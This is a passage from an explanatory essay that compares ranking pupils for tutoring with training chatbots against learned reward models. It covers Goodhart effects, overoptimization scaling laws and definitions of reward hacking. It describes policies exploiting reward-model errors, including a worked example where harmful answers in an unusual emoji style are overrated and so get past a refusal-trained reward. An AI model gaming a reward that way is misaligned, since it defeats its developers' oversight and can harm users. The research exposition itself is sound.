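A lottery would gain 2 points per place, so the raw ranking captures about half of the possible improvement over a lottery and the shrunken ranking almost three quarters. Squared error and regret fall together here. The shrunken estimate minimizes expected squared error, so better estimation is enough and the district needs no ranking loss or decision loss. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat for this reason and recommends using Bayes' rule, which is where the shrinkage formula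 comes from.

*Making the cut* (2013) observes that ranking by expected effect favours units with little noise. In the example, a small school rarely gets a place even if its true effect is large. The ranking is the right choice for total benefit given what the district knows, but the fact that it usually leaves out small schools is a reason to collect more data on them.

Ranking by statistical significance would be a worse way to allow for noise. According to *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025), it tends to favour units with very precise estimates and modest effects. For example, a school with an estimate of 2.5 and noise of 0.25 has an estimate-to-noise ratio of 10, while a school with an estimate of 5 and noise of 1 has a ratio of 5. The first school would rank higher, although its expected effect is about 2.5 and the second school's is about 3.5.

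The formula requires m and s², which the district has to estimate from the schools themselves. This approach is known as empirical Bayes. Coey and Hung compare it with ranking by someone who knows the true distribution of effects. If that distribution belongs to a known family, such as the normal, the extra regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of units, although the estimate of the distribution improves only in proportion to 1/√n. Coarse estimates were good enough for allocation for the same reason. Simulations based on 4,677 internet experiments, with the task of picking the best tenth, fitted this rate. (The comparison leaves out regret that even the better-informed person would suffer because of noise.)

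Shrinkage can also do harm, because the standard method assumes that the size of the noise is unrelated to the size of the effect. Suppose that small schools are few and gain 4 points on average, while the others average 2. Pulling the small school's estimate of 5 towards the overall average gives about 2.6, below the large school's 2.8. Pulling it towards the average for small schools gives 4.2, well above 2.8.

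Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this problem in estimates of how well children from poor families who grow up in each US neighbourhood do later in life. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisier estimates but tend to be better places to grow up. For a few of the 15 outcomes studied, selecting neighbourhoods by conventional shrinkage gave worse results than selecting by the raw estimates. Chen's method, which lets the average vary with the noise, selected better neighbourhoods. In simulations, it also achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for every outcome, against an average of 70% for conventional shrinkage. An earlier housing programme in Seattle had used conventional shrinkage, but for an outcome where the problem is mild, so shrinking still beat the raw ranking.

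### When a few errors are enormous

In all these examples, noise lowers the benefit of selecting but never removes it. This result depends on the errors having light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies increasingly strict selection on a metric that equals the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between the metric and the goal within the selected group falls towards zero, but very slowly, and the average of the goal keeps rising. If instead the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, so that an error ten times as large is rarer only by some fixed factor, the average of the goal rises at first but later falls back to where it would be without any selection. An extreme value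 of the metric needs either a very good case or a very large error, and with power-law errors the large error is the more likely explanation.

We can roughly imitate heavy tails by supposing that, in 1% of the schools with equal noise, a misplaced decimal point produces an estimate between 20 and 100 that is unrelated to the true effect. The table gives the true gain per place.

| Share of schools treated | Perfect knowledge | Normal errors | Normal errors plus 1% wild ones |
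|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.80 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 3.75 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| 2% | 4.42 | 3.71 | 2.94 |
| 1% | 4.67 | 3.88 | 2.00 |

If prediction errors are normally distributed, the average effect among those treated always rises as the district restricts treatment to a smaller share of people with the highest predicted effects. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises only up to a point, and when the district treats only the top 1%, it does no better than choosing people at random.

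For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction much smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. Even at a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is 14%. This rough guide is sensitive to the assumptions. In one example where the goal is also heavy-tailed, selection becomes counterproductive only at about one case in four million.

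This danger is small in most allocation problems. A district with 200 places for 1,000 pupils is not very selective, and an average over many pupils usually has roughly normal errors. The danger is greater for small groups and for doubly robust scores when one treatment is rare. If only 1% of pupils with a particular kind of record had a tutor, the score multiplies the outcome model's error for each of those tutored pupils by 100, so an error of 4 points becomes 400.

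Bayes' rule can help here too, provided that the analyst knows about the heavy tails. Someone who knows about the decimal points will treat an estimate of 40 as a probable mistake and give that school an expected effect of 2. This recovers almost everything that the wild errors cost. Heavy tails therefore defeat ranking by the raw estimate, because a higher estimate no longer implies a higher expected effect. (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the same distinction to learned rewards in AI training.)

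When errors are independent of the goal, the worst result in the table is that selection does no better than a lottery. Selection can do worse than a lottery if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero at every value of the goal but have heavier tails where the goal's value is lower. Stricter selection then makes the average outcome worse without limit. An allocation of tutoring could resemble this case if the pupils whom tutoring harms also had the least reliable records.

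### When the optimum lies where data are thin

A model that does very well on the usual tests can still mislead when it extrapolates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to tutoring. Suppose the gain rises steadily with weekly hours, reaches 10 points at 9.9 hours, and then falls to zero at 10 hours because pupils give up. A trial assigns hours at random between 0 and 10, and the district fits a straight line through zero. The root mean squared error is only about 0.6 points, but the line keeps rising, so the district chooses 10 hours for everyone. The predicted gain is 9.95 points, and the actual gain is zero.

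Collecting more data doesn't help, and neither does checking the choice with a second model fitted to separate data, because that model will be the same straight line. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden collapse is unlikely in practice, but argue that models with many characteristics leave much more room for errors of this kind, which seems right. Regularisation, the usual way to restrain a flexible model, can cause the same problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards a common value. This overstates the effect wherever the true effect is below that value.

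The example is consistent with the earlier guarantee that regret per person is never more than the root mean squared error. That guarantee applies when the error is measured in the same population that the district allocates among. Here, the trial spread pupils over all doses, and the policy moved all of them to a dose that almost nobody had received. Filling K places with a fixed treatment is safer if the trial sampled the same population. With places for a fifth of the pupils, the mean squared error among those chosen can be at most five times the overall figure. The guarantee no longer holds when the district uses the model on pupils unlike those in the trial, such as the pupil who scored 5.

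Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method of using predictions both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published refugee-matching studies that used this method had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, but the method would have produced similar estimates if they were not. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision and reported the improvement, 53 likewise relied on predicted outcomes to measure it.

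To avoid overstating the benefit, analysts can measure it with held-out data from a randomised trial, as they do when they draw a Qini curve. This corrects the predicted benefit but doesn't by itself improve the allocation.

### Is squared error itself a Goodhart proxy?

Noise and extrapolation affect the step where the district uses predictions to select people. The mismatch between squared error and regret arises one step earlier, when training selects a model by its squared error. This mismatch is less clearly a case of Goodhart's law.

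There is a good argument that this is a case of Goodhart's law. Analysts want benefit but minimize squared error because it is easier to work with, so squared error is a proxy in the ordinary sense. Optimizing it harder can also reduce the benefit. In the example with five groups of pupils and places for one group, a larger trial brings least squares closer to the lowest possible squared error but makes the average result worse.

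Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a more general version of this argument about machine learning in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. A trained model always differs from the best possible one because the model class is limited, the data are finite and training stops before it reaches the optimum. They argue that without a mathematical description of these gaps, we can't distinguish them from the kind that causes failure under strong optimization.

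The argument against treating squared error as a Goodhart proxy is that the limit on regret guarantees the best possible allocation when a model has no squared error. Chen proves a similar result for selection after shrinkage. A typical Goodhart proxy has no such guarantee, so the goal can suffer even when the measure is perfect. A hospital that predicts costs perfectly still ranks its patients by cost rather than by medical need, and pupils who answer every test question correctly may have learned only what the test covers.

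The two sides disagree mainly about whether prediction error can reach zero. With enough data, it can if the model can represent the true effects. The losses before then are ordinary estimation error, and calling them Goodhart's law adds little. If the district insists on a straight line and the effects don't follow one, the error can't reach zero, and the problem is much more like Goodhart's law. It most resembles the extremal form that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which someone relies on an oversimplified relationship.

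Even then, Goodhart's law fits imperfectly. The remaining error still puts an upper bound on the regret, although often a loose one. The usual symptom, a result worse than predicted, is also missing. The falling line predicted a gain of 3 points for the group it ranked first, and that group gained 4. The district would have been pleasantly surprised and would not have known that another group could have gained 7.

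The choice of label matters mostly because of the remedy it suggests. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how far they optimize. A district whose model can fit the true effects would lose benefit if it followed similar advice and settled for a less accurate model. Even for the five groups, a more flexible model or a loss function based on the allocation would be a better remedy than a smaller trial.

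## The same gap in AI alignment: accurate reward models and poor policies

Companies that train chatbots face a version of the district's problem. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and paying people to grade every answer during training would be too expensive. So companies usually train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. As with predict-then-rank, the first step is to make accurate predictions, and the second relies on them even where they are wrong.

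### From human comparisons to a policy

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, using the same pairwise loss as models that rank treatment effects.
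3. The developers adjust the chatbot's policy, meaning the probabilities of its possible answers to each prompt. They maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative to the third step. The chatbot writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

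| | Tutoring | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Model of each pupil's gain | Reward model |
| Training loss | Usually squared error | Pairwise loss on human choices |
| Selection | Tutor the K pupils with the largest predictions | Train the policy to score highly, or pick the best-scoring of n answers |
| True objective | Total gain in test scores | How good the answers really are |

The second row differs in an important way because reward models already train on a pairwise ranking loss. They also have better labels than any treatment model, since people can compare two answers directly. If learning the order were enough to produce good decisions, we would see good decisions from chatbots.

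Developers also use AI judges or automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, instead of people. Wang and colleagues argue that these have the same weakness. For example, a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes a check on the final answer.

### Low error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward, weighted by how often each action appears in the training data and divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Their two main results point in opposite directions:

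- Take any data distribution that gives every action some probability, and any positive limit on regret. If the error is small enough, every policy that maximizes the learned reward stays within the limit.
- Now fix the error at any positive value. There are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can have an error this low and still lead to a policy with high regret.

In the first result, the required error depends on the rarest action in the data. When a chatbot answers a single prompt, its regret is at most the reward model's error on the chosen answer plus its error on the best answer, by the same argument that limited the district's regret. But an answer that makes up a share q of the data adds only q times its error to the average. An average error of ε therefore allows an error of up to ε/q on that answer, so the guarantee requires ε to be below q times the permitted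 regret. With 10,000 equally common answers and a permitted regret of 0.1, the average error must be below 0.001% of the range. Real chatbots have far more possible answers, since ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences.

The general bound also covers tasks with many steps and depends on the rarest action in the same way. According to Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper, the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

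The second result holds whenever there is a bad policy whose actions together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then overrate only those actions and be right about everything else. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain enough harmful answers in ordinary English for the reward model to learn to penalize them, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If such answers make up 0.1% of the data, overrating them by the whole range of the reward adds only 0.001 to the average error. A policy that maximizes the learned reward may then give only those answers.

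Collecting data more carefully cannot always help. If there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, however the developers distribute their examples. Fluri and colleagues prove that when there are at least 1/ε harmful policies that don't overlap, every data distribution is unsafe at error ε.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original one does not remove the problem either. A small enough error in the reward model then guarantees a policy better than the original, unless the original was already the best available under the penalty. But if the data contain too little of what the worst policy does, the trained policy can still have high regret.

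These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model would fit it, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri et al. accept that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much these results explain the failures of real chatbots.

### How far selection can concentrate errors

The district's guarantee did not depend on rare cases in this way. Its regret per pupil could not exceed the mean absolute error, whatever the pattern of errors, because the district chose from a fixed list of pupils and could give each only one place.

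Selecting K of N pupils can raise the average error by a factor of at most N/K, because each pupil's error has a weight of 1/N in the average over all pupils and 1/K in the average over those selected. With 200 places for 1,000 pupils, the average error can rise at most fivefold, even if the model's worst errors are all on the pupils it selects. A policy has no such limit, because it can give a rare answer every time. If that answer made up one in a million of the original answers, the weight of its error is multiplied by a million. If the answer never appeared in the data, the factor is unlimited.

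Best-of-n sampling is between these two cases, because it selects one answer from n and the factor is n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved an upper limit on its regret with two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second, √(n × mean squared error), grows with n, and they constructed cases where the regret grows this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the root mean squared error is 0.1, the second term is 0.2 for 4 answers and 1 for 100 answers, ignoring constants. Regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, so a limit of 1 guarantees nothing. In one of their tests, on school maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

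A proven limit also applies to every method of using a given reward model. In the worst case, regret is at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error), where C measures how much more often the policy used for comparison gives its answers than the original policy did. For a district that replaces a lottery with a ranking, C is N/K. The two problems therefore have similar mathematics and differ mainly in the size of C. For a foundation that funds one school out of 5,000, C is 5,000, which is closer to the chatbot's value than to the district's.

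### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimized more strongly against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of a good answer. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled.

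The gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

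When errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing a higher score always raises the expected true reward, as it did for the district's schools, so such errors can't explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had a different distribution of errors or suffered from another form of Goodhart's law. One possible explanation is that the proxies made errors on answers that were rare in the training data.

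The fall in quality also occurs without a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on human comparisons, much as direct policy learning chooses a treatment rule without predicting effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these algorithms when GPT-4 judges quality.

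Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit B on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and B).

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, with B growing like log M.

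The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward under best-of-n sampling, and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak in that case. It is somewhat stronger for the larger proxies. The results clearly rule out a peak that grows in proportion to M or √M.

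The theory behind the formula treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and optimization as choosing among them using noisy comparisons. This is the district's problem with only one place to allocate. The theory shows how much improvement is possible, but not why true reward can fall. Its proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, the same kind of estimate that shrinkage produces for schools, so optimizing it harder can never lower the expected true reward. Overoptimization therefore requires a reward model that is overconfident about some answers, as real ones evidently are.

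KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) likewise argues that distance alone cannot show whether changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompts is most vulnerable to a flawed score.

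### Accuracy and what a policy learns

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. For each of the 90 proxy-gold pairs, they compared the improvement from optimizing the proxy with the improvement from optimizing the gold model directly.

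The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for 0.75. More importantly, they found that reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of very different quality.

Part of the reason is that accuracy counts all pairs equally, like a pairwise loss that ignores the cutoff. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO, which optimizes harder, when it compared excellent answers with middling ones.

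Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn extremely slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair of answers correctly. Suppose a chatbot gives each of two answers half of the time. Gradient training increases the log-odds of the better answer at a rate proportional to the difference in reward. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the policy improves fifty times more slowly at first than with rewards of 1 and 0, although both pairs of rewards rank the answers the same way.

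Multiplying the rewards by 50 would solve this, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model can still use most of that scale on answers that the policy almost never gives, for instance by giving gibberish a very low score and all sensible answers nearly the same high score. Razin and colleagues measure this problem by the variance of the reward across the policy's own answers. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.

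They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary ones had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the ordinary models even worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the improvement from such a proxy levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

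None of this matters for filling K places, because sorting takes a single step and uses only the order of the scores. A pupil who leads by 0.02 points gets the place as surely as one who leads by 20. Best-of-n sampling also uses only the order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Gradient training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

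### When a proxy is safe to optimize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe proxy by how it ranks policies. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean, and cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms even though it is worth less.

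This requirement is stricter than an allocation needs. Take the six pupils with gains of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and a model that predicts 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The model puts the pupils in the right order, so sorting by its predictions gives the best allocation at every budget. But with two places, tutoring Ada and Fay has a predicted total of 10 and a true total of 10, while tutoring Ben and Cal has a predicted total of 9 and a true total of 14. The model ranks the worse pair higher, so it is hackable. This error doesn't affect the allocation, because sorting picks Ada and Ben. Skalse and colleagues rule out such cases because training a policy is a gradual search that may stop at any policy, including one far from the best.

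Ranking individual answers correctly is also not enough to rank policies correctly, because a policy is a lottery over answers. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 10, 8 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 2 and 0. A policy that tosses a coin between the first and third answers averages 5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the second answer has a true reward of 8 but a proxy reward of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such lottery is allowed and the true reward is not constant, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For a single choice of answer, ranking all policies correctly requires the proxy to get the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards right. If there are finitely many policies, as when a district chooses K specific pupils without a lottery,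 other unhackable proxies always exist.

They conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable, but accept that their definition may be too strict. A hackable proxy can still lead to good results, as in the example of the six pupils. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had. The falling line for the five groups of pupils meets this definition if the reference policy is a lottery. Its correlation with the true effects is about 0.04, and using it to choose four groups gives a worse result than a lottery.

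### Different remedies

The closest parallel with treatment allocation is the choice between training a policy directly on preference data and fitting a reward model first. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF, which fits a reward model first, with direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known direct alignment algorithm. With unlimited data and well-specified models, they perform equally well. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and if only the policy is misspecified, RLHF does at least as well as DPO.

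With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even when both models are well-specified. If the true reward depends on only 10 of 1,000 features, a reward model that uses this sparsity can have an error roughly 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constant factors. Elmachtoub and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared estimating first with decision-focused learning.

Decision-focused learning carries over less well to chatbots as a remedy. It can work for a district because a trial contains pupils like those the district will later choose between. Comparisons of a chatbot's original answers contain almost none of the strange answers that optimization may find, so a decision loss that uses only those comparisons cannot correct the reward model's errors on such answers. *DT²* (2026) extends the decision-focused approach to learned simulations of sequential decisions, and trains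 the simulation to rank a given set of candidate policies well. This is closer to the district's problem than to open-ended training, because the candidates are known in advance.

Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and make selection more cautious. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n sampling that limits how much more often an answer can appear than under the original policy. Its guarantee does not get worse as more answers are sampled.

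Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. If the proxy and the true reward both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case improvement is

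r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²),

where s is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures its distance from the reference policy. The first term rewards a high score, and the second penalizes distance.

Applying the formula to treatment allocation shows how much the N/K factor matters. If the reference policy is a lottery, then χ² = N/K − 1. Suppose the predictions are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects. The table gives the average improvement over a lottery among those treated, in standard deviations of the true effect.

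| Share treated | If errors are independent and normal | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.40 | −1.78 |

As selection gets stricter, the worst case rises and then falls, like Gao and colleagues' curves. With a correlation of 0.9, a district that treats a fifth of its pupils is sure to beat a lottery, but one that treats 1% is not. In the worst case, nearly all the error falls on the people selected, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

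For a fixed number of places, though, this robust method would choose the same pupils as predict-then-rank. Every set of K pupils has the same χ², so the set with the best worst case is the one with the largest s, which contains the K pupils with the largest predictions. Robust optimization would change the allocation only if the district could use lotteries or decide how many pupils to treat. A chatbot's policy can distribute probability over answers in infinitely many ways, so the same method changes what the chatbot does.

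Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and RLHF. Its worst-case results were better than those of the method from *Correlated Proxies*, as expected of a method that trains on the worst case, and its true rewards were competitive. The method requires a value for the correlation r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward, and the paper offers no principled way to choose one. The correlation also places no limit on how bad a policy's actions could be if the reference policy never took them. Liu and colleagues left those cases out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.
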